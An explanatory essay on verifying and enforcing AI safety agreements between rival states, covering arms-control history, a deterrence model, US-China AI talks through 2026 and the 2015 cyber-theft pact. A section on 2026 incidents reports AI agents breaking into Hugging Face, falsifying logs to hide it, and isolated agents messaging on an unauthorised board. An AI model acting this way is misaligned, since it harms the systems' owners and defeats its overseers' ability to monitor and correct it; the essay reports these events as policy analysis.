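# Enforcing AI safety agreements between rival states: verification, accountability and postponed scrutiny

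## What it takes to hold a rival to a safety promise

States that prepare to fight each other sometimes also promise each other restraint, because each fears a danger it cannot remove alone. Between 1972 and 2010, the United States signed five agreements on nuclear forces with the Soviet Union and three with Russia. Since 2023, Washington and Beijing have also reached a few tentative understandings about artificial intelligence (AI). A safety pact is an agreement of this type, written or spoken, in which the parties commit to limit or report conduct that endangers them all. No higher authority enforces it. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, point out that the nuclear treaties created no independent body to collect data, settle disputes and compel obedience. Each government judged the other's compliance for itself and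 took its complaints to a joint commission.

Whether a government should ever overlook a rival's conduct for the sake of an AI safety agreement depends on what sustains the agreement.

### Five steps from promise to response

An enforceable pact needs a defined promise, monitoring, verification, a judgement of breach and a response. Suppose, for example, that two rival states agree that nobody on their territory will train an AI model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP), a figure chosen only for illustration. Engineers use FLOP to measure the amount of calculation, or compute, used in training.

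The promise has to define precisely what it covers. Podvig and Woolf trace many of the early US-Soviet disputes to vague wording. Negotiators would have to decide, for instance, whether further training of a finished model counts toward its total, and whether to restrict preparations as well as the training itself. The treaty banning all nuclear tests forbids explosions but not preparations for them, and Ifft writes in *Witness for the Prosecution* that evidence of preparations does not even entitle another party to request an inspection. Under an AI agreement written the same way, a state could build an enormous data centre and breach nothing until the forbidden training run took place.

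Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does. For a compute limit, the obvious thing to monitor is the AI chip, the specialised processor on which large models run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that they stay there, while the operator keeps a register of what the chips do. If each chip sustains 10^15 FLOP per second, 100,000 chips reach the limit in about 116 days. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could do the same work in the same time if the links between them were good enough, and Scher and Thiergart warn that progress in distributed training is making such arrangements more practical. Monitors may therefore have to visit fairly small sites.

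Verification uses this information to judge whether a party is keeping a specific promise. Here the verifier checks the register, adds up the chip-hours it accounts for, and asks whether enough remain unexplained for a forbidden run. The answer will often be uncertain. According to Ifft, inspection teams under the US-Soviet treaties could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because an inspector in the field sees only one place at one time.

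Somebody with political authority must then decide whether the finding amounts to a breach of the pact. Ifft distinguishes between late or faulty paperwork, breaches that matter mainly because politicians and newspapers take them up, and breaches that alter a military balance. The law of treaties reserves the term "material breach" for repudiation of the treaty or violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A late declaration of chips and a secret run at ten times the limit would both break the compute pact, but a government that treated them alike would either destroy the pact over minor faults or let serious violations pass. Few governments have a routine for this decision. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) reported that the United States was the only country that formally assessed others' compliance, and it probably would not have done so without an order from Congress.

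The response is whatever the other parties do next, from a private complaint to withdrawal.

One Cold War dispute went from detection through public accusation to a return to compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required each side to place large early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Washington raised the matter in the joint commission in 1983 and published its finding the next year, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance. The politics of the moment mattered as well as the facts about the radar. Podvig and Woolf doubt that the radar had much military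 value, and they note that the public accusation came shortly after President Reagan announced a missile defence programme that was itself incompatible with the treaty, and that the accusation gave him an argument against his critics.

### Iklé's question

Most debate about arms control around 1960 concerned detection, such as whether seismographs could pick up a secret nuclear test. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that detection was half of the problem. He had developed the point a year earlier in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). A government considering cheating weighs the gain against what will happen to it if the other side finds out. Even a very high chance of detection will not deter it if it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (Iklé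 1961, quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*).

Iklé trusted few of the possible reactions to a violation. The world soon forgets a violation. Economic and political sanctions work better on cautious violators than on bold ones, and the injured country may hesitate to impose them because it has other long-term policies to protect. Iklé divided military reactions into "restorative" measures, which recreate the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and punitive ones, which go further. He thought restoration alone was a weak deterrent, since a violator could gain by escaping notice and would only return to his starting position if caught. To deter violations, the other side had to show that it would accept higher military spending and a sharper arms race after a breach, which is hard for a government that signed the agreement to avoid both.

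Forty years later, Roberts found the situation somewhat better than Iklé had feared. States had built specialised commissions and inspectorates, and they had learned more about when sanctions work. But he also found a difficulty that Iklé had not foreseen. In treaties with many members, a violation often endangers only the violator's neighbours, and the other members see little reason to help respond. This problem might be smaller when a threat would harm every party, but only if the parties see the particular breach as part of that threat.

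### What an inspector also sees

If a response is ready, better detection makes the promise safer, but inspection can also reveal information that a rival could exploit. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses this tradeoff to explain why states refuse to allow as much inspection as possible. In its model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to be sure that it does not. The monitored state can open itself to inspection or stay closed, which leaves the other side with spies and satellites. Any deal has to meet two requirements. Inspection must make detection likely enough that cheating is not worthwhile (the transparency requirement). It must also not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by arming, than to keep the deal (the security requirement). If the minimum openness needed for transparency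 is above the maximum that security allows, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides and they make no deal.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which the United States took as a sign of guilt. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction instead to concern for Saddam Hussein's security. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams, and the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. Inspectors who could prove that the weapons were gone would also have learned how to get past his security. Koblentz finds no evidence for the older explanation, that Saddam wanted to keep Iran unsure whether Iraq still had the weapons, whereas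 captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing the risk that inspections posed to the regime.

The trade-off varies in severity. Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which take years to build in open dockyards and so could be monitored without inspectors. They agreed no limits on aircraft or armies. Those limits would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure does not measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused, and Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), also gives weight to the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest at home.

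Commercial firms own many of the data centres covered by the compute pact, and civilian sites hold fewer state secrets than missile factories do. But the same chips can serve a hospital or an intelligence agency, and an inspector who wants to rule out a forbidden training run has to learn something about what the chips are doing instead, which may be secret. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues regard this trade-off between verification and secrecy as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements. They advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that inspectors can visit them later at less risk.

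### How much detection is enough

A simple repeated game brings detection and response together. The payoffs are illustrative and estimate nothing about any real government.

Suppose the two states renew the compute pact every year. While both keep it, each gains 3 a year. A state that secretly trains a larger model gains 5 in the year it cheats. If the pact collapses, both race, and each gains 1 a year from then on. The discount factor, δ, is 0.9, so a gain next year counts for nine tenths of the same gain this year. The other side detects cheating in the year it happens with probability q, and for now we assume that detection always ends the pact from the next year onward.

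A state that complies for ever collects 3 + (0.9 × 3) + (0.81 × 3) and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. By the same sum, a collapsed pact is worth 10. A state that cheats once collects 5 now. After that it faces a future worth 10 with probability q and 30 with probability 1 − q, discounted by 0.9:

5 + 0.9 × [10q + 30(1 − q)] = 32 − 18q

Compliance pays when 30 is at least 32 − 18q, so when q is at least 2/18, or about 11%. With C for the payoff from mutual compliance, T for the payoff from undetected cheating (the temptation) and P for the payoff after collapse, the general condition is:

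q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − C) / (δ(C − P)) = (1 − 0.9)(5 − 3) / (0.9 × (3 − 1)) ≈ 0.11

The threshold is the same for a state that plans to cheat in every period. It is low because a cheating state risks a future loss of 18 for an immediate gain of 2. Changing the assumptions can change the threshold considerably.

| Change to the game | Lowest detection chance per period that deters |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
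| Collapse follows only half of all detections | 22% |
| Cheating pays 10 instead of 5 | 39% |
| Discount factor of 0.6 instead of 0.9 | 67% |
| A false alarm ends the pact in 5% of periods in which both comply | 21% |
| Punishment pushes the cheat's payoff down to 0 instead of 1 | 7% |

The second row illustrates Iklé's argument. If the other side responds to fewer than one detection in nine, even certain detection fails to deter. His doubt about restorative measures applies only to some states. Ending the pact deters a state that values the pact, but not one that gains little from compliance. If C falls below 1.4 and the other numbers stay the same, the required chance of detection exceeds 100%.

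The model has no figure for what the victim of cheating loses, and it assumes the victim will end the pact, although collapse also lowers the victim's payoff by 2 in every later period. It includes no downside to better detection, but under the trade-off described by Coe and Vaynman, each extra point of q may expose a secret. It counts the gain from a single act of cheating only once, while a model trained in secret might give its owner a lasting lead. A yearly period would also be too long if the forbidden run took 116 days. A similar concern about timing is why American and Soviet negotiators aimed to detect militarily significant violations early enough to offset them. However, the model may also overstate the gain from cheating, which would be worth less than 5 to a government that believed a forbidden training run could itself cause the disaster both sides fear.

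### What a government can put off

Deferred scrutiny means deciding to examine a partner's conduct later, or not to act yet on what is known about it. The consequences differ considerably depending on which conduct the government sets aside.

A government may set aside what its partner did before the pact. In the compute example, the partner might have smuggled chips or trained a very large model the year before signing. Forgiving this does the pact little harm, but failing to examine it can do more. Monitoring starts from a baseline declaration, the partner's first account of what it holds, and if nobody asks about smuggled chips, they will be missing from every later count.

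Setting aside a suspected present breach can undermine the pact itself. Suppose satellite images show an undeclared site drawing as much power as a large data centre, and the government decides to say nothing until after a summit. Monitoring has worked, but judgement and response have stopped. If the partner comes to expect this, the chance of a response in the game falls, and a long silence also lets the cheat collect its gains for several periods. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington is habitually "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the process. Ifft, who is far friendlier to arms control, also saw a reluctance after the Cold War to face inconvenient compliance questions. Washington does not always hold back, however. In the Krasnoyarsk case, it pursued a violation of doubtful military importance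 for years, and the treaty survived.

Finally, a government may decline to press its partner over conduct outside the pact, such as repression at home or a war elsewhere. Jailing dissidents does not weaken a government's promise about compute, though staying silent about it does moral and political harm. In practice, rivals find it hard to keep the subjects separate. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes American officials who would not want to trade concessions that help Russia win in Ukraine for arms control, and Russian officials who would rather keep arms control as a bargaining chip for talks about the war. In Iraq, the American campaign to overthrow Saddam was outside the disarmament terms, but it was a large part of why thorough inspection was too dangerous for him to accept. Criticising a partner's repression is very different from organising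 a coup, but a government that suspects the first will lead to the second has a reason to keep inspectors out.

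## The US-China understandings on AI, 2023 to 2026

The leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, opened a dialogue on the risks of AI, and promised to set up an incident channel, a fixed line through which governments warn each other of a dangerous event. American officials also say the two sides reached a spoken understanding about military AI at a meeting in November 2026, but China's account of the meeting does not include it. The two countries have not agreed to limit compute, or to any other restraint that an inspector could check by counting.

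### From Woodside to Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping held the first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister appeared convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI, and that they authorised talks between officials in Switzerland the following year.

Those talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, attributes this to Chinese officials' suspicion that any American proposal to restrict a capability is a trap. They had some reason for suspicion, since Washington was already limiting the chips that Chinese companies could buy, and a country in second place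 may well wonder whether a safety limit would keep it there. Sullivan also believes that Chinese leaders cared less than Americans about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, so the risk of losing control of it seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that they were so indifferent. He says that Chinese technologists follow American work closely and that leaders of China's top laboratories openly complain about their lack of compute.

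Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the lapse of the Geneva channel to weak institutional support. Generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff ran the channel, and neither government had an institution supporting them with both technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over those models. The channel lapsed when the US administration changed.

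One result of this period came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes the accord more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which includes the sensors and software that warn of an attack and present options to a commander. A government could put AI into all of those systems and still leave the final decision to a person, which would comply with the Lima statement but violate the broader agreement the newspaper describes. The Lima statement probably required little of either government, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on anything about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found them uninterested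 until the spring of 2026.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that their interest revived because of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic whose ability to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Shortly before President Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, a senior US official told reporters that the two countries should set up a channel to communicate about AI.

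Only China announced a result on AI after the summit. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 19 May that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI, and the South China Morning Post (2026) reported his confirmation that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue. Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington had issued no parallel statement by the time of the Asia Society analysis that summer. The White House had published a list of results under the title *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which presented American workers, farmers and industry as the beneficiaries. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine of stable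 relations.

The Asia Society analysis treats the American silence as an early sign that Washington's institutions were less ready for the dialogue. Domestic politics may also have played a part. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that month that there was almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw a winner-take-all race. The dialogue took place four months later, so the silence was not a refusal. But when only one party announces a promise, the other can drop it without explaining why.

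### What the two governments published in September

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. On the morning of the summit, 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

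The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The new term was used because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said that Xi had agreed to the term, but China's State Council wrote "AI" throughout when it published nearly the same two commitments a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so on a literal reading an "SI incident" might not have happened yet. Nobody seems to read the term that way, and the dispute over it is harmless for now.

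Neither government explained which events would call for a warning or what the warning would contain (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit group that works on crisis communications, describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did agree to speed up separate work on communication between their militaries in a crisis, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

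### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had set out modest aims nine days earlier, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

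In Beijing's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries "should" strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. This is one leader's proposal. The agreement that Xinhua does report concerns an action plan for the relationship as a whole, and there is no mention of military AI.

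Bessent gave a different account on CNBC the next day, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In that interview he described the understanding in three ways: humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. If a general orders an attack and releases a hundred drones that pick their own targets, the third version permits it because a human launched the operation. The first forbids it, unless the general's order counts as involvement in every later choice. The second could be read as permitting or forbidding it.

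Trump went further at a press conference on the same day as Bessent's interview, saying that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when officials would negotiate them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called the announcement a significant change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. Trump had just said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two leaders as taking opposite approaches. His positions can be compatible, since a president may reject rules made by an international body and accept a bargain between two governments. Nobody can tell whether Trump has accepted such a bargain until the guardrails are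 written down.

The US broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. The leaders had an opportunity to write it down. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) records that on the day of the meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to discuss nuclear risks. Officials may have run out of time to draft a text on AI, Beijing may not have wanted one, or Treasury Secretary Bessent may have described a friendly exchange as something firmer. In any case, if China later fielded a weapon that Washington considered too autonomous, American diplomats could quote only Xi's general remark about human control and Bessent's account of the understanding.

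The table applies the same tests to each promise, going by what the governments have made public.

| Promise | Written or spoken | Terms defined | Information owed | Who judges | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, November 2024) | Written statement | Only in part: it names the decision but does not say what counts as control | None | Nobody named | None stated |
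| Dialogue on AI (announced by Beijing in May 2026, by both in September) | Written, in separate texts | No | An exchange of views | Nobody named | None stated |
| Incident channel (Washington, September 2026) | Written, in separate texts | No: "incident" is open | Warnings, with no agreed content | Nobody named | None stated |
| Humans involved in major military actions (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Spoken, by Bessent's account | No: "major" and "involved" are open | None | Nobody named | None stated |
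| "Joint guardrails" (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Spoken, by Trump's account | No content yet | None | Nobody named | None stated |

Like the AI promises, the US-Soviet nuclear treaties named no judge, but they did contain definitions, exchanges of data and a joint commission for complaints. The AI promises have none of these, so a government that suspected a breach would have trouble even stating its complaint. Officials may have settled more in private, but if so, they have not told the public. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding.

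### The incidents of 2026 as a shared threat

Real cases of runaway AI emerged between the May and September summits. In July, during what was meant to be a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

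Agents of this type are close to being a shared threat, one that both governments can expect to suffer from and neither can remove alone. An agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can reach a server in Shanghai as easily as one in Sydney, and Chinese regulators have no power over the laboratory. The incidents gave both governments a concrete example of the danger that the Chinese delegates in Geneva had called theoretical. They cannot have given the governments the idea of a channel, which goes back to Woodside, or of the dialogue, which the two sides agreed in May.

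It is harder to say whether Beijing now fears that danger as much as Washington does, because Xi's remarks about human control also serve his diplomacy. Roytburg observes that they echoed speeches at the UN Security Council the day before and let Beijing look like the responsible party. Two months earlier, Beijing had launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries. The Hugging Face attack also gave Chinese technology some good publicity. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them in its defence, so it used an open model from China instead.

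The two governments also disagree about where the danger comes from. China can argue that American companies are driving everyone toward the frontier, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. Bessent, in the interview about Shenzhen, said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used for cyberattacks and that an American lead was the best defence against them. So each government has a reason to want warnings from the other, but less reason to admit that its own companies are a source of the danger.

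### What an incident channel needs

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a telephone line between Washington and Beijing would be useful only if both governments had domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and technical staff to handle the reports. Whether the channel survived a period of tension would then depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

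The Hugging Face attack shows why domestic reporting comes first. A government cannot use a channel to share information it does not have. The agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the victim had been a Chinese bank, the Chinese government would have had more than a week to form its own theory about an American intrusion before anyone in Washington could explain it.

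The US federal arrangements that might supply such news are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. On 29 September, four days after the White House announced the incident channel, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is also voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Washington can therefore promise to tell Beijing what it learns, but these arrangements don't let it guarantee that the companies will inform it. China already makes companies register and test their models, so a reporting duty would be a smaller step there, but the Asia Society analysis finds no Chinese body with a clear mandate to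 evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

Experts already disagree about the threshold for notifying the other government. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the attack by American AI agents on Hugging Face, an American company, under Triolo's test, but might not have under Chan's. The Australian breach would have met neither test unless the damage spread. A low threshold gives early warning but requires governments to disclose embarrassing domestic failures, while a high one may delay the call until the harm is done. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson would also separate research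 accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI, and would quickly refer any incident involving nuclear command systems to both leaders.

The people who answer the call must understand the incident and be able to reach someone who can act on it. Few people in Washington can do both. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has more experience of testing advanced models than any other US agency, but it has no regulatory power. The White House forced out the center's new director in April after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. The National Security Agency has much more influence in government, but a spy agency is awkwardly placed to talk with China. Bessent has the president's trust, and he leads the talks because they grew out of the trade negotiations, but he has a small staff and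 his department has little experience of AI.

Triolo's requirement on sensitive information is the hardest to meet, because a useful warning explains how the agent got in, which also shows others how to get in. A single warning therefore involves the same trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. The trade-off already affects US policy. Under the June order, security agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which models have dangerous cyber abilities, so US officials could hardly offer it to Beijing as a common threshold.

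The channel will probably work best for accidents that the other side was about to discover anyway. If an American agent is already inside a Chinese network, Washington has reason to call promptly, because silence would look to Beijing like an attack. But if an agent escapes inside an American laboratory and staff stop it before it gets out, a call would bring Washington only embarrassment, even though Chinese laboratories might learn something from the event. Even a prompt call is weak evidence that an incident was accidental, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also claim it was an accident. Washington and Beijing have started with alerts, whereas Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Security Council that countries should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments,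 and then create a global alert system.

### Chips and copied models

The two countries kept competing during the talks. In April 2026, a month before the Beijing summit, the White House's science and technology office alleged in a memo that Chinese groups were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, the Los Angeles Times reported. Distilling a model means training a cheaper one on its answers until the copy performs nearly as well. The office also described distillation as a safety problem because it removes the original model's protections. It did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the campaigns, so the summit could still go ahead.

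On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Existing controls covered direct sales, but Chinese companies could still rent time on American chips in data centres in third countries, which the new rules aim to prevent. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chinese companies could still buy one fairly advanced Nvidia processor, the H200, under licence, though Bessent said they were ordering few. After the summit, Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none.

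None of this appeared in Beijing's account of Shenzhen. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times he was not surprised, since Beijing wanted to emphasise the overall direction of the relationship. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". So for now, both governments can argue over chips while they discuss safety. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants this arrangement, in which the two countries manage the risks jointly and the United States keeps its lead.

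It is easy to keep the safety talks separate from export controls while the talks demand nothing that involves chips. A limit on compute would end that separation, because inspectors would have to count the same processors that the November rules keep out of Chinese hands, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Each Chinese answer about where the chips are would also help American officials enforce export controls, so Chinese negotiators would have a better reason than in 2024 to suspect a trap.

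### How far the talks can go

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to keep competing. Another reason for doubt, according to the Los Angeles Times, is that Beijing claimed to be behind in earlier negotiations over trade and cybersecurity and won concessions that Washington came to regret. Chinese commentators were also suspicious, arguing before the autumn talks that Washington wanted them only because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

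Shenzhen has so far added two spoken promises and nothing in writing on AI, which is little evidence against McGuire's view. He does think the talks can help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes a strategy based on the same low expectations. Sheehan argues that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach, but that each country has its own reasons to avoid a catastrophe and will make its most important safety decisions at home. Under his approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", dialogue should help each side get better at what it already wants to do. The Americans could share ways of testing whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operators. They could also learn from Chinese regulators, who have required registration and testing for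 years without, in his view, slowing innovation much. Some tests would reveal how to build the dangerous ability they test for, so he suggests as a rule of thumb that a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable is probably worth giving even to an adversary.

This strategy does not depend on trust. Sheehan accepts that American officials could not take a Chinese assurance at face value, but he thinks a long technical conversation shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. The Geneva talks cast some doubt on that claim. Sullivan concluded that the Chinese found the danger abstract, while Remler, who was in the room, doubted Chinese claims to be indifferent to AGI and unaware of its risks. Better-qualified delegations might have learned more. Sheehan also insists that China must never be able to trade safety measures for looser chip controls, because a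 government that adopts safeguards only as a concession will apply them half-heartedly.

Parallel safety works for measures that benefit a country whatever its rival does. A laboratory that tests its agents before giving them internet access protects itself, even if its rivals are careless. But a government that holds back a more powerful model on its own may lose its lead, so it needs a promise from its rival to do the same and a way to check that the rival is keeping it. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough as the technology develops, and treats binding agreements as a bonus for later.

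Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University judges the summits by whether their agreements become working arrangements that no longer need the presidents' attention. The Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty reported in *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) that Trump told Fox News Xi plans to attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, the next opportunity for the two to meet. When they last met, their governments had still not said publicly what would count as an incident.

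## The 2015 US-China agreement against commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, he and President Obama announced that neither government would steal business secrets through computer networks to help its own companies. This promise was far more exact than anything the two countries have since said about AI. They also agreed on a hotline and a twice-yearly dialogue about hacking, eleven years before they announced an incident channel for AI. In 2016 American experts thought that China was keeping the promise, but in 2018 American officials accused China of breaking it. The agreement allowed no inspections, so neither judgement was based on one.

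### The promise and its limits

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the visit contains the central promise, that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Whether a theft breaks the promise therefore depends on its purpose. Chinese military hackers who copy the design of an American jet engine break it if they are helping a Chinese manufacturer sell a competing engine, but not if they are helping their air force study the engine's weaknesses.

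The pact did not cover ordinary espionage. Obama said that his government did not spy for commercial gain, so by his account the promise required nothing new of the United States. Xi described a broader commitment. According to the transcript in The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he said through an interpreter that neither government would engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties", without mentioning commercial purpose. Taken literally, his version would forbid the theft of the engine design in both cases.

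Because of the word "knowingly", a government accused of a breach could deny that it knew about the hack, as well as denying the hack itself or its purpose. Obama told reporters that Xi had said he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of China's 1.3 billion people, and Obama said he completely understood.

The two governments also promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Ministers would meet twice a year, beginning before the end of 2015, to review how quickly and how well each side had answered. The hotline was for disputes over those requests. The agreement appointed no one to judge whether either government had stolen anything, and it gave neither side the right to examine a network or a company suspected of receiving stolen files. China's delegation was to include the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service.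 American investigators who traced an intrusion to that ministry would therefore have to ask the suspected hackers' colleagues for help.

The fact sheet contains no penalty either. The threat of one came from an April 2015 executive order that let the US government freeze the property of people and organisations behind serious cyberattacks. Obama warned China about cyber theft on 16 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. He told business leaders that his government was preparing measures to show Beijing that the United States was more than "mildly upset". At the news conference with Xi, he said the United States would use sanctions and its other tools "either retrospectively or prospectively", and would watch whether actions followed words.

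Washington therefore did not agree to overlook past theft in exchange for the promise. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* that the United States could still act against Chinese companies that had already benefited from stolen information. American prosecutors had charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, in 2014 over stolen data on Boeing and Lockheed military aircraft. He pleaded guilty in March 2016, six months after the summit. Washington could take such measures without Beijing's consent, but Beijing had never agreed to them as the consequence of a breach.

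### What FireEye counted

The most detailed public evidence on compliance came from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. The company reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. It identified 262 network compromises between early 2013 and mid-2016, defining a compromise as a successful remote entry into a victim's network. Of these, 182 affected organisations in the United States and 80 affected organisations elsewhere. The data came from FireEye's investigations for clients, the networks it monitored and its threat-detection products.

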